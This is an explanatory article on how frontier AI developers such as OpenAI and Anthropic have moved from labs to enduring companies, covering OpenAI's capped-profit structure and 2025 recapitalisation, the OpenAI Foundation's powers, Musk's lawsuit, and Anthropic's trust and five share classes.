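# How AI Labs Plan to Become Enduring Companies

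## What does it mean for an AI lab to become an enduring company?

AI labs, or frontier AI developers, are companies that train some of the most capable AI systems in existence. The best known are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers started in 2021 and which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, which is part of a much larger technology firm. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that being a lab or a startup was no longer enough and that it had to become "an enduring company". It was proposing to give investors ordinary shares in the business, and it argued for the plan by describing its own history in three stages.

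### From donations to shares

The first stage began in December 2015, when OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, an organisation without owners that must spend its money on a stated purpose. OpenAI (2015) announced that backers had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. OpenAI later reported raising only $137 million in cash, along with at least $100 million in cloud computing credits and discounts. This was enough for a while, because OpenAI's researchers thought that progress depended more on key ideas from top people than on big computing clusters.

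Engineers train a language model by feeding it text, having it predict what comes next, and adjusting its internal numbers (billions of them in a large model) so that later predictions are slightly better. All of this is arithmetic on specialised chips, and doubling both the count of internal numbers and the amount of text roughly quadruples the arithmetic. Because larger models trained on more text kept getting better, a developer that wants the strongest model has to buy more computing capacity ("compute") for each new model than it did for the last.

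The second stage therefore began in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, because it expected to need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. OpenAI later said it had then expected to spend around $10 billion in total to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Investors could now take profits, but only up to a cap. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI raised a little over $100 million this way and then $1 billion from Microsoft, which Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called petty cash.

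OpenAI had about 100 employees at that point, and it intended to work only on new technology, with no commercial products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. That plan lasted about a year. By 2020, OpenAI had to show that its technology could bring in revenue in order to raise more capital, so it built its first product. It released ChatGPT in 2022, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 million people used it every week, most of them without paying. Each answer used computing power, so OpenAI had to pay for running its models as well as training them. OpenAI then released its o-series models, which "think" at length before they answer and perform better when they use more computing power.

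The enduring company appears in the third stage. By then, large firms were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Hays (2024) noted in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* that OpenAI had recently closed a $6.6 billion round, the largest in the history of venture capital, and was already seeking more money, including from investors whom the profit cap may have put off.

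OpenAI wrote this history to support a proposal, and its argument is weakest on why the nonprofit should stop controlling the business, which Hays reported was also part of the plan. Computing costs adequately explain only why OpenAI needed investors and why those investors disliked a cap. OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control before it completed its restructuring in October 2025. A year later it was aiming to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. This suggests, but does not prove, that investors had objected to the cap much more than to the nonprofit's control.

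The $10 billion estimate now looks far too low. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic had $4.58 billion of revenue in 2025 and has promised to spend over $70 billion on computing within twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. The company was five years old when it made the last of these promises. It has to endure in the literal sense, because a supplier that builds data centres for a contract running to 2045 needs its customer to still exist then.

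### Shares, votes and duties

A share is a portion of a company's ownership. Its holder gets the same portion of any profit the company pays out, and of the price if someone buys the company. Each share usually carries one vote, but a company can issue shares with many votes, shares with none, or shares that carry votes but no right to money. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 41% of the companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about a tenth of the company but cast 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters through a single special share that pays them nothing.

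Shareholders mostly vote on the board of directors, the small group that hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The quickest way to see who controls an AI developer is therefore to find out who picks its directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation picks them, and it controls the business through this power. It held only 26% of the business, OpenAI Group, when the restructuring closed, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure* it appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, adds that the nonprofit can halt the release of a model on safety grounds and that it is not the only party that can remove directors.

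Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a nonprofit owe it to the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI's 2019 for-profit arm was unusual because the duty to OpenAI's Charter (its statement of principles) came before making money for investors. The investors' paperwork disclosed this in a large purple box at the start.

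A public benefit corporation, or PBC, sits between the two. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists as the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit written into its founding document. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Becoming a PBC can move a company towards a public purpose or away from one, depending on its previous structure. An ordinary corporation that becomes a PBC gives its directors more to weigh than shareholders' money. But OpenAI complained in 2024 that its old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, and the PBC form was meant to allow this.

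In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, after which anyone can trade them on an exchange. Anthropic (2026) completed its IPO on 20 November 2026, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. The sale raised about $93.5 billion, more than 600 times the cash OpenAI had raised from donors in its nonprofit years. Nearly all of the money went to Anthropic, and the rest went to its co-founders, who sold a small part of the shares.

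Revenue figures for AI labs are often run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. A company that takes in $4 billion in October has a run rate of $48 billion, even if it took in next to nothing in January. In October 2026, a source told Reuters that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers. This did not mean that OpenAI had ever earned $50 billion in a year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate can be far higher than its actual annual revenue.

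A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. The developer writes these rules and can generally change them. They matter here because outsiders can check whether a developer kept a promise to run a given test before a release, whereas it is hard to hold anyone to a mission to benefit humanity.

### What it is that endures

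OpenAI's phrase combines at least three things that can last or fail separately: the business, how it is controlled, and its purpose. Some hypothetical cases show the difference.

An AI lab can endure as a business without keeping its original purpose. For example, a developer might set out to build AI tutors for poor schools, then discover that banks will pay much more for fraud detection. Twenty years later, it could be large and profitable, with no school using its products.

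Suppose a trust holds an unbreakable right to elect a developer's board, but the developer cannot pay for the data centres it has leased. It sells its chips and lets its staff go. The trust's control over the board survives, but the directors it elects have no business left to run.

Suppose a big technology firm buys an AI developer, and the founders' special voting rights end with the sale. The new owner happens to believe in the developer's mission, so it keeps the safety researchers and gives them more money than before. The mission has survived the loss of the voting rights that protected it, but it now depends on the owner not changing its mind.

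Companies can plan for the first two kinds of survival with some precision. Contracts and cash reserves help keep a business going, and lawyers can write rules for who will control it after events decades away. Anthropic's rules already cover the time after its founders. Once the founders' special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

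Purpose is harder to pin down, partly because its wording can change. In 2015 OpenAI's goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it no longer mentioned financial return. OpenAI says it changed the words to serve the same goal. That claim has some merit, since the 2015 announcement presented freedom from financial obligations more as a help towards a good outcome than as an end in itself. But OpenAI had also given outsiders that freedom as a reason to trust it, and anyone who relied on that reason lost it in 2019.

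A second shift came with the 2024 post and drew less notice. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that its structure would work until the mission was complete, which implies that the mission would end once safe AGI had been built and its benefits shared. In 2024 it wrote that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". An organisation with a continuous objective has to last indefinitely, not just until a task is finished, and there is no end point at which someone can check whether it did what it set out to do.

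### Are they still labs?

In *You don't have to tell them "labs"*, the novelist Sloan (2026) argues that people outside the AI companies should stop calling them "labs". He grants that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began as a lab, but says all three are now normal companies, and that the word gives them a kind of innocence and the glamour of Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm. He accepts that these companies contain labs, but doubts that any of those labs is as far removed from practical use as Bell Labs was. His best evidence is a job title, since a firm hiring "Growth Account Executives" is a company. He makes one exception for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the secretive developer co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which he says might just be a lab.

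People on the other side mostly don't argue for the word; they go on using it. The Bloomberg reporters Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, called Anthropic a "frontier AI lab" in the very article that reported the largest IPO of all time, and they explained the term by what such firms build, the most advanced models for difficult problems. One can make a case for them. A frontier developer sells the output of its research, and that output goes stale in months. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with the warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If that is right, research is the thing the rest of the company hangs from. (He also thinks that Anthropic wanted the filing to make it sound as normal as possible.)

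Still, this shows only that the business depends on research. A drug company's business does too, and nobody calls Pfizer a lab. Sloan has the better argument about what these organisations are. The facts are hardly in dispute, and OpenAI itself concedes, by using the phrase "more than a lab", that it has added something to the research. The word affects which questions people think to ask. They ask what a lab has discovered and whether it publishes, whereas they ask who owns a company, who can fire its chief executive and whether it can pay its debts.

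The answers to those questions vary considerably between developers. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven of them in July 2025, it found that three had a special legal form (OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI). Google DeepMind was part of an ordinary listed company, Meta was one itself, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were ordinary for-profit firms. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. OpenAI ruled out a 2026 IPO (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would probably be ready for one in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*). The main American-listed or American-based developers stood as follows in December 2026:

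| Developer | Legal form | Who holds control | Main source of money | Listed or private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | Investors; sales, mostly to corporate clients | Private |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees with no financial stake) elects most directors; co-founders cast 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | Sales of Claude; investors | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
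| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a for-profit company | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's other businesses, chiefly advertising | Alphabet is listed |
| Meta | For-profit company | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Advertising | Listed |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit company | Elon Musk | SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its IPO | SpaceX has been listed since June 2026 |

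## How did OpenAI change from a nonprofit lab into a company with shareholders?

OpenAI changed in two steps. In 2019 its nonprofit set up a for-profit company that limited investors' returns, and in October 2025 OpenAI converted that company into one with ordinary shareholders. The nonprofit controlled the business both before and after the conversion, at least formally. But its financial claim on the company has changed, and its mission now takes priority over shareholders' interests on fewer questions than before.

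### The capped-profit company

Under the 2019 structure, investors and employees held claims on the for-profit company's future profits. Each holder's payout was capped, and profits beyond the caps were to go to the nonprofit.

An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. Suppose the investment carried a claim to 1% of the profits, a figure invented for this example. If OpenAI one day paid out $50 billion, the investor's share would be $500 million, which is below the cap, so the investor would keep all of it. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the share would be $10 billion. The investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $9 billion, whereas an ordinary shareholder with 1% would keep the full $10 billion.

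The cap therefore had no effect unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies ever. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI had presented the cap as a way to ensure that outsized profits from AGI would benefit humanity. The nonprofit was also supposed to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept such a system off the market.

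Investors in young companies lose money on most of their investments and rely on a few enormous successes to make up for it. A cap limits what they earn from those successes. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its later investors' caps, so it is hard to say how much the caps cost them. A cap of 100 times would hardly have mattered to anyone who bought in at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, since OpenAI would have had to return nearly $16 trillion before it took effect. Either the later caps were much lower, or investors disliked the complexity of the arrangement more than the limit. The Decoder noted that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly claimed about 49% of the profits. A new investor therefore had to work out what would be left after Microsoft's share, everyone's caps and the nonprofit's remainder.

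OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different reason for dropping the cap. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, he wrote that it "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. Competition had made the cap a handicap, since rivals could offer the same investors shares without one. Removing it still costs the nonprofit a great deal if profits turn out to be enormous despite the competition, though it changes little if profits stay so modest that hardly any investors would have reached the cap.

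### The plan to separate the business, and its reversal

The December 2024 plan covered much more than the caps. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares, at a valuation set by independent advisers, and hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. This would have made it a rich foundation with a minority stake in an AI developer. Press reports in January 2025 valued the proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain puts this at between 9% and 19% of the business, depending on which valuation of OpenAI is used.

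The attorneys general of Delaware and California were an obstacle to the change because both oversee charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She opened her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

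On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control of the company that makes ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025). OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The office of Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, says that she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, prompted the change.

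The reversal applied only to control. The for-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation and remove the caps. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025), Altman said that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had reaffirmed that it would invest up to $30 billion on these terms. If Altman described SoftBank's position correctly, this is the best evidence that large investors could accept the nonprofit's control as long as they got ordinary shares.

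OpenAI still needed the deal to close, because investors could have withheld money they had committed if the conversion failed (Urwin, 2025, *OpenAI's For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?*). This probably gave the attorneys general more leverage, since they could delay the deal by going to court. By September, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*), over three times the figure reported in January. Some of that increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage stake also grew.

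### Who got which shares

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, an exchange of the old claims on the company for new ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, in the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These were the percentages at closing, and existing holders' percentages shrink whenever OpenAI issues new shares to raise money, unless they buy some of those shares.

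The Foundation also got a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI describes the extra shares as "significant additional equity" but does not give a number.

The table gives a rough calculation of whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit. It assumes that all the old caps together came to $1 trillion (another invented figure), that everyone reached their cap at the same moment, and that nobody dilutes the 26%. It leaves out the warrant. Press reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's share of the old company at about 2%, on top of its right to everything above the caps.

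| Total profit OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's part, old structure | Foundation's part, new structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The lines cross at about $1.35 trillion in profits. If the caps total some other amount, C, the lines cross at C ÷ 0.74, because above that point the remainder the nonprofit would have received under the old structure is more than 26% of all profits. The nonprofit therefore does better under the new structure unless OpenAI's profits pass the crossing point, which would be more money than any company has ever made.

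Critics care most about those extreme futures. Not For Private Gain calls the deal a loss for the public unless the 26% and the warrant match the expected value of the old rights, which it considers unlikely. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because it was selling its claim on trillions of dollars if AGI went well. This argument has some merit, because a world in which one company earns several trillion dollars from AI is probably also one in which many people have lost their livelihoods to it, and the cap would have sent money to a charity in that case.

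OpenAI can answer that a claim on wealth far in the future can't fund any work today. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) argues that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and the Foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for health research and technical ways of reducing AI's risks. If the years before AGI matter most, money received early could be worth more than a larger sum later.

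No one can settle the argument without the old caps and the terms of the warrant, and OpenAI has published neither. The attorneys general saw more than the public did, but California's agreement contains no finding that the price was fair. Instead, it lists fairness to the nonprofit among the OpenAI statements that the state relied on as accurate.

### What the Foundation can do

OpenAI's promises to Delaware and California are the best guide to the Foundation's powers, because OpenAI cannot abandon them unnoticed. They appear in Delaware's list of conditions and in a memorandum that OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) signed on 27 October 2025.

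The Foundation controls the business through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds these shares, only its board can appoint directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. These rights do not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake in the company, which is 26%.

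The Foundation's second source of power is its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Californian memorandum required OpenAI to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

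On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to balance the two.

OpenAI also accepted several smaller duties. It must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever research, models and staff time it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. On paper, the safety committee could therefore demand that OpenAI's engineers help it examine a model.

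### Does the mission still control the business?

OpenAI argues that nothing essential has changed. The nonprofit still appoints the board, the company has the same mission, and in Taylor's view the arrangement keeps "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Altman goes further, arguing that putting AI tools in everyone's hands is one of the most direct ways to fulfil the mission. Doing this takes hundreds of billions of dollars, so by this argument a company that can raise the money serves the mission better than a purer one that can't.

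The agreements largely support OpenAI on safety. They forbid directors to weigh shareholders' money against safety, and they let a committee stop a release. These protections go far beyond what the December 2024 plan offered. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed that plan, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on it.

Outside safety and security, OpenAI's claim is weaker. Before 2025 the mission came before profit on every question. Now directors may consider shareholders' returns when deciding, for instance, whether to lobby against an AI law. Some questions could be classed either way. If OpenAI planned a companion chatbot that made lonely teenagers spend six hours a day talking to it, one director might call this a safety issue and another a product decision. The Californian memorandum doesn't define the boundary, but it counts everything the safety committee does as a safety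 and security matter. The committee can therefore bring a doubtful case into that category by taking it up. The extent of the committee's authority is less clear, because part of it rests on a September 2024 board resolution that the critics have asked OpenAI to publish.

The nonprofit has also lost some of its special control over AGI. Urwin reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now run through 2032, even if OpenAI reaches AGI before then. The Foundation could still stop OpenAI from releasing AGI if it was dangerous. It no longer has the right to withhold AGI on the grounds that selling it would harm humanity in some other way, such as by putting too much wealth in a few hands, but it could replace directors who insisted on selling it.

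The critics also say that the nonprofit has lost its independence, and on this question who sits on the boards matters more than what powers the boards have. In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight directors of the Foundation: Taylor, Altman, Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. Seven of them, all but Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI had promised that a second director would leave the Group's board within a year of the recapitalisation, which would cut the overlap to six if nobody else joined or left.

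OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". One group also governed everything under the old structure, but its only duty was to the mission. The seven now have that duty when they meet as the Foundation, and a duty to balance the mission with shareholders' interests when they meet as the company. The Foundation can fire the company's directors, but for most of its board that would mean firing themselves. Not For Private Gain warns that if they put the company first, this power will be effectively meaningless as a check on the business and will mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

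Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because he sees no sign that it has ever made the business follow the nonprofit's values. That is too strong, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023. But he was back within days, which suggests that the board had less power in practice than it had legally.

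The attorneys general responded to the overlap between the boards mainly with training. Directors who serve on both must take a yearly course on keeping their duties separate, taught by OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This may help a conscientious director notice a conflict, but it gives nobody a reason to resolve it in the mission's favour. A new director with no tie to the company would do more. The critics asked for one, but California's terms call for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, so OpenAI can comply by reassigning an existing director.

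OpenAI writes that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, which is true, but shareholders can remove them too. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group's founding document allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation could make such a removal difficult. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. The Foundation would also appoint the replacement.

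The OpenAI Charter looks weaker than either side suggests. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain counts the requirement that OpenAI Group follow the Charter as an important concession. Delaware's condition supports this reading, since it has the company use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. California's memorandum describes the Charter as the principles the company will use, but requires OpenAI Group only to publish it. The promise isn't in the company's founding document, as the critics acknowledge, so it would be hard to force OpenAI to keep it.

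Finally, the Foundation can give up its control, because the Californian memorandum lets its board decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares. The attorney general must get at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors, but cannot veto these changes. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duty to the mission. The threat of such a case is a real obstacle to giving up control, because the directors would find it difficult to explain why a charity was surrendering a company like OpenAI. Still, the arrangement will last only as long as a board made up mostly of the company's own directors wants to keep it, or a state official is willing to sue.

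### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to undo the conversion in court. He had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million in its early years, and he started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of stealing a charity. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping them.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused in March 2025 to block the conversion before a trial. At a hearing she had asked why Musk put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. His lawyer replied that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust", Fortune (2025) reported. Musk said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. In January 2026 the judge thought the evidence for this was unclear but let his main claim go to trial, according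 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial, as Particle.news' *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case* reported. His remaining claims were that OpenAI had misused money given for a particular charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that the defendants had profited from it unfairly (unjust enrichment). He wanted the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring.

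OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations had come with no promise to stay a nonprofit, and that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company and left after failing to get control of it. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. This is a good answer to the complaint that the charity ended up poorer, but a weaker one to a donor who says he was paying for a nonprofit lab rather than a larger endowment.

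On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The deadlines barred him from suing over harm from before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its findings and dismissed the claims.

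The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI answered only the questions about deadlines, according to the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", which was closer to what the jury had decided than the claim by OpenAI's lawyer that it confirmed the lawsuit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. But Musk was wrong to add that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, because the jury did not reach that question and no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

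Musk announced an appeal at once, but he could not simply file one, because other parts of the case were still open. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal without waiting for the rest. She had not granted it, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, when a Chinese-language review of the case, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, appeared some time after 10 August 2026. This was still the latest reported position in December. (xAI does have an appeal against OpenAI under way, but in a separate case about trade secrets.)

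The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing competitors. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. The judge has expressed doubts about Musk's claims, given how fierce competition in AI is. MLex (2026) reported that on 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. The litigation does not limit the attorneys general. If OpenAI breaks its agreement with California, the state can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

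## Who controls Anthropic, and who can overrule whom?

Anthropic divides control between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. Founder LLC, through which seven co-founders vote together, decides almost everything else that comes before shareholders. Neither group alone can easily overrule the other, but the founders have the stronger position because the trust probably needs their agreement to fill the seat that gives it a board majority.

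### The trust and its trustees

The trustees of a trust hold property and must use it as the trust's rules require, usually for the benefit of particular people, such as the children of someone who has died. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, and has no such beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers to make sure the company combines profit with its stated public benefit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They helped draft it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they are a better source on how it works than on whether it works well.

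The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. The share pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it, but it lets them elect and remove the Class T directors. Anthropic phased this power in, letting the trust elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Under an earlier certificate of incorporation (the founding document that sets out shareholders' rights), the last step was due in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader quoted this rule in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch. By October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust elected four of them.

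Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees now pick their own successors, who serve one-year terms. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about each appointment but do not need their consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a five-member body. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, are also trustees. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported.

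Trustees get hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). So they don't get richer when Anthropic's share price rises. That is a real safeguard, but it doesn't remove every tie to the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a job like that has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it.

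His departure left the trust with three members, and vacancies have been a recurring problem. AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that the trust had not replaced two departed trustees or filled an empty seat on the board. In October 2026, one of the four board seats that the trust could fill was vacant, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Electing directors is the trust's one major formal power, so each empty board seat weakens the trust.

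The trustees also have smaller rights, including advance notice of certain important decisions. They can ask for any information or resources they reasonably need, but the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety. None of this lets them stop Anthropic from releasing a model, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release at OpenAI. If Anthropic's trustees thought a model was too dangerous to sell, they would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them.

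### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money. The table combines descriptions of the filing by NDTV Profit and Mowshowitz.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Right to money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders personally and other shareholders | General shareholder matters, including the election of directors other than Class T directors; one vote per share | Yes |
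| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, and a charitable fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing Class T directors | No |

Class N shares keep Google and Amazon, which have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, from influencing it through shareholder votes. The shares generally become Class A shares if the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. (OpenAI also has Class N shares, but those give the OpenAI Foundation its control of OpenAI.) Mowshowitz writes that employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

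An investor with 10% of the Class A votes would have 4.99% of the general vote, because all Class A votes together make up 49.9% of it. The investor would own less than 10% of the company, since Class N holders own part of it without voting. Even if every other Class A holder sided with the investor, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%.

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many shares Anthropic issues. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the share's number of votes adjusts to the number of other votes. If there were 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 12.05 billion. Most founders with special voting rights instead have a fixed number of votes per share. With a fixed 10.04 billion votes, Anthropic's founders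 would fall to about 45.6% after the new issue and lose their majority.

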